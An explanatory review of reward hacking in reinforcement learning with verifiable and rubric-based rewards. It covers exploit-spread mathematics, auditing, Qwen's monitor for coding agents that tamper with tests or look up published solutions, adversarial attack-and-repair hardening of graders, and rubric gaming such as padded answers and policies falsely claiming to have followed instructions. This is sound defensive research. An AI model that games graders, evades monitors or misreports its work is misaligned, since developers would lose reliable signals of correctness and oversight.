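*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when exploits spread in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses pass-or-fail graders. It divides attempts into correct ones, exploits (wrong attempts that the grader accepts) and rejected ones. It assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects correct work.

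Let C be the probability of a correct attempt and H the probability of an exploit. The average reward is the acceptance rate, p = C + H. Training raises p, and it makes no difference to the reward whether C or H supplies the increase. If q = H ÷ p is the share of accepted attempts that are exploits, then C = p(1 − q). Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

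In the simplest example, a policy chooses among three possible answers to one prompt, one of each type. Under idealised training in tiny steps,

growth rate of ln(H ÷ C) = (1 − p) × (H − C)

Training favors whichever accepted answer is already more common. If the policy solves the task 20% of the time and exploits the grader 5% of the time, the exploit becomes less common relative to the correct answer. If it solves the task only 1% of the time, the same exploit becomes relatively more common. An exploit that does little harm on an easy task can therefore become the policy's main behavior on a hard one.

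In real policies, an update that favours one type of attempt also affects the others, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Leakage can help or hurt exploits. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones and exploits are shorter still, training towards shorter answers helps the exploits most.

In one simulation, only the share of exploits among the attempts accepted at the start varied. With a 10% share, correctness rose throughout. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. A score for the grader alone couldn't have predicted all three results, because only the policy's starting behavior differed.

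### What the grader's own feedback can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that the grader's verdicts are not enough to catch exploits during training, however many the developer collects. The complete record of a run, with every prompt, attempt, verdict and update, is the same whether every accepted attempt was correct or a third were exploits, because the grader gives the same verdicts in both cases and the policy therefore receives the same updates. An alarm that relies only on this record must go off in both cases or in neither.

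Corrections have the same problem, because the record would stay the same if correct attempts and exploits swapped labels. A correction that suppresses exploits under one labelling would therefore suppress correct work under the other.

The proof means that a rising reward, by itself, is no evidence that the grader is sound. It covers only methods with no other information about what counts as correct. It doesn't count against reading the attempts, because a reviewer who understands the task has such information. So does a developer with a second set of tests.

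### Auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts

Moya and colleagues also tested whether a limited number of independent checks could correct training. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the flawed grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned reward for a wrong answer. The team first taught a half-billion-parameter model all three kinds of answer, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

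In the corrected runs, the team checked whether each answer in a random sample of accepted answers was truly correct. It used the exploits it found to estimate which direction of change in the weights would make exploits more likely. It then moved the weights in the opposite direction, after removing the part of this correction that would have slowed the rise in acceptance.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
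|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO with the flawed grader | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter took 72 checks per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. A simpler correction, without the step that protects acceptance, took longer but ended at least as high, so the independent labels mattered more than that step.

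The set-up made the exploit more likely, because the team had taught the model to copy the hint, and made the fix more likely to work, because the audits never made mistakes. People could not practically check a quarter of all accepted attempts in a large training run, so a developer would need an auditor that is cheaper than human reviewers but still more reliable than the grader.

### Qwen's monitor for coding agents

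The Qwen team's closest equivalent to an auditor is a program that examines how a coding agent reached its solution. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. After that, exploiting known weaknesses in the environment no longer helped agents pass. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery, for example, passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. But attempts that searched for the published solution passed 72.3% of the time. Although these made up only 4.3% of all attempts, training would reward them more often than ordinary work.

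The monitor checks each attempt's commands, network use and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and a match reduces the reward. After each training interval, the team sampled attempts from the current policy, mainly ones that had passed or had triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts in these attempts, and the team added recurring ones to the list for the next interval.

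The table shows the results on three variants of SWE-bench. A "clean" pass is one that the monitor doesn't flag. The last two columns are the sums of clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean: no monitor | Clean: monitor | Flagged: no monitor | Flagged: monitor | All passes: no monitor | All passes: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% | 77.84% | 65.68% |
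| Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% | 74.49% | 67.17% |
| Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% | 54.04% | 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, because its pass rate was 7.7 points higher. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high while the clean rate fell sharply.

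The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor used in training also determines which passes count as clean. Training penalized whatever the monitor flagged, so a fall in flagged passes was almost guaranteed. If the policy found a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, passes that used it would count as clean. The comparison may also understate the performance of the model trained without the monitor, since some flagged passes could be real solutions by an agent that looked somewhere it shouldn't have. Independent labels for a random sample of unflagged passes would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

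### Does the grader's author have to foresee every exploit?

Qwen's tests stayed the same while the monitor changed. This supports the view that hardening a grader against exploits can be a separate job from writing it: one person writes a reasonable grader, and monitors and reviewers repair it as problems appear. If so, a benchmark that tests only first drafts would measure a useful skill, even if those drafts are easy to exploit.

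Automated hardening gives this reply more support. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the grader's code. In their remedy, one agent looks for an exploit, another patches the grader, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patch hasn't made the grader too strict. The cycle then repeats on the patched grader. With Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, this loop cut the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17% on 77 tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, except on benchmarks with fatal design flaws.

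Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the grader to a separate environment that received only the files needed for grading. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacked and repaired the grader with full access to its code. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did against the resulting graders on 102 tasks, both when it worked honestly and when it was told to cheat.

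| Version of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without seeing the code | Attacks that succeed with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair from a stored set of attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| The same, without checks on honest work | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

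Searching for attacks repeatedly worked better than repairing the grader once, because each repair changed which attacks were worth trying. The separate environment provided most of the protection against attackers who couldn't see the code, and setting one up takes no skill at writing graders. When repairs were made without checks on honest work, the grader rejected more honest work, the same weakness that models showed on VerifierBench.

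An attacker with access to the code still succeeded 63.1% of the time. A policy in training normally can't read the grader, but it gets far more tries than these attackers did and learns from each reward. So neither 12.1% nor 63.1% is a forecast of what would happen in training.

The division of labour also has limits. Someone has to recognise an exploit before anyone can repair it, and a reviewer who misreads the task in the same way as the author will miss it. The loop also relies on known honest solutions, which Zeng and colleagues required for all 102 tasks, so a builder whose task nobody has solved would lack that protection. Repairing a grader without making it too strict also takes skill at building graders, so a separate hardening stage moves much of the need for that skill from the first draft to the revision.

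### How far the current benchmarks test this

The proxy benchmarks and the direct ones differ in how much pressure they put on a grader.

| Benchmark | Do attempts adapt to the grader? | Independent measure of success | Revision after seeing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench, TestGenEval | No | Reference code | None from a policy in training |
| Eureka | Yes, a policy trains on the reward | Fitness, supplied by people | Yes, over five rounds |
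| VerifierBench | No, 798 fixed attacks | Audited labels | Only after the writer's own tests |
| Veritas | No | Official verdicts | Only after the writer's own tests |

Unit-test benchmarks hardly test resistance to exploitation. SWT-Bench uses accidental bugs and TestGenEval uses planted ones, but nobody designed either kind to get past the model's tests.

Eureka comes closest to testing this. A policy that exploits the reward function gets a high reward but low fitness, and Eureka gives GPT-4 both numbers. But someone has to supply a sound fitness measure first.

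VerifierBench includes deliberate attacks. Yin and colleagues don't adapt them to the grader under test, but the experience with mathematical graders suggests that even fixed attacks are a useful warning. Veritas is a less demanding test. On τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues use an agent's run, the same run without its last database change, and an empty run, none of which is an attempt to deceive the grader.

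### A benchmark under training pressure

To test this skill properly, evaluators would have to go further than VerifierBench and either train a policy on each submitted grader or have an agent search it for exploits. Searching takes much less compute, so they could search every grader and train on only a sample. They would have to use the same policies and the same budget for every competing model. They would also need policies of different strengths, since a strong policy may easily find an exploit that a weak one never does.

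They would then need a measure of success that neither the grader's author nor the policy can see. It must also be separate from any monitor used in training, or the result would have the same ambiguity as Qwen's clean rate. Human review of a random sample of accepted attempts would be enough to detect widespread exploitation. If all 100 attempts in a sample are correct, the true share of exploits is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

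Finally, the model should see the attempted exploits and get a chance to revise its grader. A new search for exploits should follow, because replaying the old ones would be too easy a test. After Zeng and colleagues moved the graders to a separate environment, Opus 5 succeeded 18.3% of the time with hints from publicly known exploits and 30.1% without them. The results of each round would have to include how much honest work the grader accepts and how many exploits it lets through.

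## How much grader work consists of rubrics and judges?

Test-writing and reward-writing benchmarks supply a definition of success. In SWT-Bench, the user's issue describes the correct behaviour, and in Eureka, people write the fitness function. A request for a company valuation, medical advice or an attractive web page comes with no such definition, so the person building the grader has to decide what makes one answer better than another. This usually means writing a rubric and having a judge apply it.

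No developer seems to have published what share of its training tasks it grades with rubrics, but some sets of criteria show what rubrics assess. *The Verification Horizon* breaks down the Qwen team's checklists for 671 web-development tasks. About 45% of the items concern function or technical quality, 19% concern content, and just over a third concern appearance, layout or ease of use. In a set of investment-banking rubrics described below, about a quarter of the criteria concern style, narrative or professional convention. These examples suggest that a sizeable minority of rubric criteria cover qualities that no unit test checks. The share is probably higher in less numerical fields than banking.

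### From a list of criteria to a reward

In most rubrics, each criterion has a weight. The judge answers yes or no for each one, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of all positive weights

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Some rubrics also have negative weights for harmful content.

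Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. The table shows scores for a short answer and a long one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby must see a doctor now | 5 | yes | **no** |
| Warns against aspirin | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends regular feeding | 1 | no | yes |
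| Recommends light clothing | 1 | no | yes |
| Says how long fevers usually last | 1 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The long answer gets the higher reward even though it omits the one thing the parent needs to know. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would give the long answer an advantage of +1 and the short one −1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this effect in real training. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured a rubric score and an "appropriateness" score. The rubric score used HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score used separate criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had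 a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

The team also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to find out what affected the reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9.

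A version with answers 42% shorter had an appropriateness of 27.1, hardly better, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the verdicts combine helped more. Sorting the same criteria into groups, without rewording them, and giving credit only if a whole group was met raised appropriateness to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure that cancels the group's credit. It reached an appropriateness of 36.8 and a rubric score of 35.0. In the fever example, putting the first two criteria in one group and the last four in another would leave the short answer at 0.57 and lower the long one to 6/14, or 0.43.

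Even ProRubric ended well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model, not clinicians, assigned the scores. The damage also depends on the subject, since the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks.

Neither SWT-Bench nor TestGenEval tests how to combine partial scores. Eureka does, so reward-writing studies may measure this part of rubric design better than test-writing benchmarks do. But in Eureka, GPT-4 had a trusted fitness score to guide it, which someone writing a medical rubric doesn't have.

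### Can models write the criteria?

A rubric grader requires both writing criteria and judging attempts against them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer looks better, for example by being longer or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judges then had to pick the better answer using either their own criteria or the experts'.

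The rubric-based judges were right about 58% of the time with criteria they wrote themselves, and the experts' criteria raised this by 27 points. The same model applied both sets of criteria, so nearly two thirds of the errors came from how the judges wrote theirs. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed implicit requirements. For instance, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest stops even if the request doesn't mention them. The judges in this study included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may have narrowed since.

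A rubric can also be worded differently from an expert's and still rank answers in the same order. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. The researchers scored eight models' answers to each question with both a generated rubric and an expert one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

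| Rubric writer | All eight answers | The experts' top three |
|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-8B | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| GLM-5 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Agreement is much weaker among the best answers. Some of this drop is statistical, because three answers of similar quality are harder to rank than eight mixed ones. But the right-hand column is closer to training, where all attempts at a prompt come from one policy.

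GenRubric is a small model trained to write rubrics, with no expert examples in its reinforcement learning stage. It writes up to eight rubrics for a question, and a second model writes an answer to suit each one. A rubric earns more reward if its answer also does well under the other rubrics. The method can't reveal a requirement that every rubric misses. The 8B version's rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

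Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found in *RubricRAG* that a general model wrote rubrics closer to human ones when the prompt included expert rubrics for similar questions. So part of the difficulty of writing rubrics seems to be knowing what experts in a field care about. Expert rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded a set of chemistry rubrics because their criteria were vague, and noticed that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench don't score highly under its rubrics.

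### Training on generated rubrics

Two methods improve a rubric by testing it on answers, much as a test writer might run a suite on broken programs. Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps. In the step that helped most, a model writes a deliberately poor answer, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists its faults, and a model adds criteria for any the rubric missed. Finally, it removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer can satisfy. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.36 for the drafts to 0.43 after two rounds, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method.

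Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health questions, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with the rival's. On 500 other questions scored by physicians' criteria, the model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.04). They didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't measure how much is lost by using generated rubrics instead. They still recommend having experts review every generated rubric.

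*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing flaws in a rubric. One agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms the fault, and another agent repairs the rubric. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes. The repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of stored pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. Accuracy was 71.7% when the first agent only described possible faults instead of writing a concrete answer.

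Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but never led the runner-up by more than 1.6 points. The attack-and-repair loop closely resembles the one Zhong and colleagues used to harden command-line graders. A good test writer also finds wrong answers that pass, so this part of rubric work may well draw on the same skill.

### Less like the experts, but just as accurate

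The studies so far measure a rubric's quality either by its similarity to an expert's or by how often it picks the preferred answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) found that these two measures can give different results. Its system, ReVeR, uses one 4B model to write rubrics and another to judge answers. The rubric writer first learned to imitate a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer above the rejected one.

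| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Match with expert criteria, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert criteria, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Picks the preferred answer, chat | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Picks the preferred answer, instruction following | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Average score of a policy trained with DPO | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Average score of a policy trained with GRPO | 56.6 | 57.4 |

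(DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. The untrained policy scored 53.9.)

The rubrics became less like the experts' but remained about as accurate. Liu and Wang attribute the change to ties, because the model writing the rubrics earned nothing when two answers tied. Yes-or-no rules often produce ties, so the model wrote fewer of them and more graded criteria for general qualities such as accuracy. Some of the rules it dropped were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

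If both stored answers are in Spanish, that rule doesn't help choose between them. But a policy could switch to English during training, and a rubric without the rule might not penalize the switch. The policy scores show no clear sign of such damage, since the two differences are small and have opposite signs. A benchmark for rubric writing would therefore have to choose between measures that disagree, and this experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

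Preference accuracy also did not predict training results for a rival system, Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM was more accurate on stored pairs than the other rival that Liu and Wang used for training, but the policy they trained on Rubric-ARM's rewards with GRPO scored 51.8, below the untrained policy. The trained policy had learned to praise its own answers by claiming to have followed the instructions. It ended 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test this way, compared with one for the untrained policy.

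Rubric-ARM's judge only reads the answers, so it has no independent way to check such a claim, whereas ReVeR's judge can run Python. In one case, the request required the letter p at least 15 times, and one answer had 16 while the other had 13. ReVeR's judge counted the p's and chose the correct answer in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge chose the wrong one every time.

### Judging a banker's spreadsheet

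A judge that can run code can count letters easily, but most professional work is harder to check because it comes as spreadsheets and slides. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, built from 24 investment-banking tasks of a kind that takes a banker five hours on average. An AI agent attempted each task once. Two bankers then independently marked each of 2,464 criteria as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

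The team sorted the criteria into nine capabilities that a judge needs. It also built a judge, Gandalf, which can open the finished files, run code and choose what to inspect, but can't alter the work. The team didn't write the table's last column, which marks the checks that resemble an ordinary software test.

| What the judge has to do | Share of criteria | Gandalf's error rate | Like a test? |
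|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% | yes |
| Compare a value with the source data | 16.2% | 4.8% | yes |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | yes |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | yes |
| Check labels and headings | 9.1% | 9.0% | yes |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% | yes |
| Assess fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.5% | 16.1% | no |
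| Check disclosures and qualitative claims | 5.2% | 10.3% | no |
| Apply accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | partly |

The first six rows cover 74% of the criteria. Gandalf was wrong on about 7% of those and about 14% of the rest. Accounting is a borderline case because a single line of code can check whether a balance sheet balances, but deciding which costs should carry a minus sign takes professional knowledge. Tracing values between files resembles a test but was hard for every judge in the study.

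Dücker and colleagues compared judges by F1 for detecting unmet criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, Gandalf scored 0.864 and cost $9.81 for the whole set. Archipelago, which extracts the files' contents before judging, scored 0.852 and cost $46.73. With GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap was wider, with Gandalf at 0.883 and Archipelago at 0.742. Gandalf scored only 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, so a newer model didn't always make a better judge.

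On a second set of tasks, in which an agent manages someone's messages and calendar, Gandalf scored 0.955 and Archipelago 0.842. A much cheaper judge that read only the agent's log scored 0.934, so direct access to the results isn't always worth the cost.

Written guidance on professional conventions did not measurably change Gandalf's F1 on the banking tasks. One likely reason is that many criteria already state the expected result, for example that a value should be within 5% of $102.1 billion. The expert who wrote such a criterion had already done the part that takes a banker's knowledge, so a benchmark that supplies the rubric doesn't test that part. It is also unknown whether Gandalf's accuracy would produce better agents, because Dücker and colleagues didn't train any.

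### Web pages that the judge never clicked

Appearance makes up a larger share of the criteria for web pages, and the Qwen team found that judging pages from code and screenshots can go wrong in training. Its static judge scored pages against checklists of about 26 items. The judge's ranking of eight models had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's rankings, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, some of which may have been ties. The low agreement matters in training because GRPO compares a few attempts at one page, whereas a ranking of models averages over hundreds of pages.

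Policies trained against static judges wrote increasingly long styling and script code. These judges don't test features such as menus or forms, so extra code that looked like a working feature could raise the score whether or not the feature worked.

The interactive judge tries the page out in three steps:

1. A model reads the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
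2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

Policies trained with this judge reached higher test scores, and their code stayed about the same length. The Qwen team attributes this to the reward now depending on how the page behaves. The judge still receives the source code, so long code could in principle still raise the score, but its input also shows when a button does nothing.

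The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages for each prompt, then fine-tuned an intermediate Qwen model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The two scores compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much better the interactive judge's choices were than another judge's would have been.

### How far coding skill carries over

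This evidence has two interpretations, each of which fits half of grader work. It could mean that rubrics make code-only benchmarks too narrow to predict much about grader engineering, or that rubric grading now relies so heavily on programs that coding skill still matters most.

Judging increasingly uses code. The judge in ReVeR's training examples ran a program in 59% of its assessments, and Qwen's list of browser actions resembles what a developer writes for an automated browser test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a format in which a criterion can point to a scoring tool. The judge then only extracts the answer and calls the tool, without deciding whether the answer is correct. A model that is bad at writing checks would struggle with much of this work.

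But a judge like Gandalf writes its code after the attempt exists, so it can open the agent's spreadsheet and find the value in whichever cell the agent put it. The author of a test suite has to write one check that works for every future attempt, and models often write checks that reject valid solutions they didn't expect. A model might therefore be a better judge than its test-writing score suggests.

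Coding skill helps less with choosing the criteria. A program can easily check whether an answer is in Spanish, but ReVeR's rubric writer sometimes left that requirement out. On RubricBench, using experts' criteria removed most of the errors, even with the same judge. A high score on SWT-Bench is weak evidence of this skill, because the model is given a description of the bug.

TestSuiteBench is somewhat closer to rubric writing, since the model has to decide which requirements to test. Even the best model's tests missed many of the planted bugs. Someone writing a rubric for a valuation or a medical answer has to make the same kind of choice without a detailed specification. A low score on TestSuiteBench is therefore a reason to doubt a model's rubrics, but a high score wouldn't show that the model knows what a banker or a doctor would ask for.
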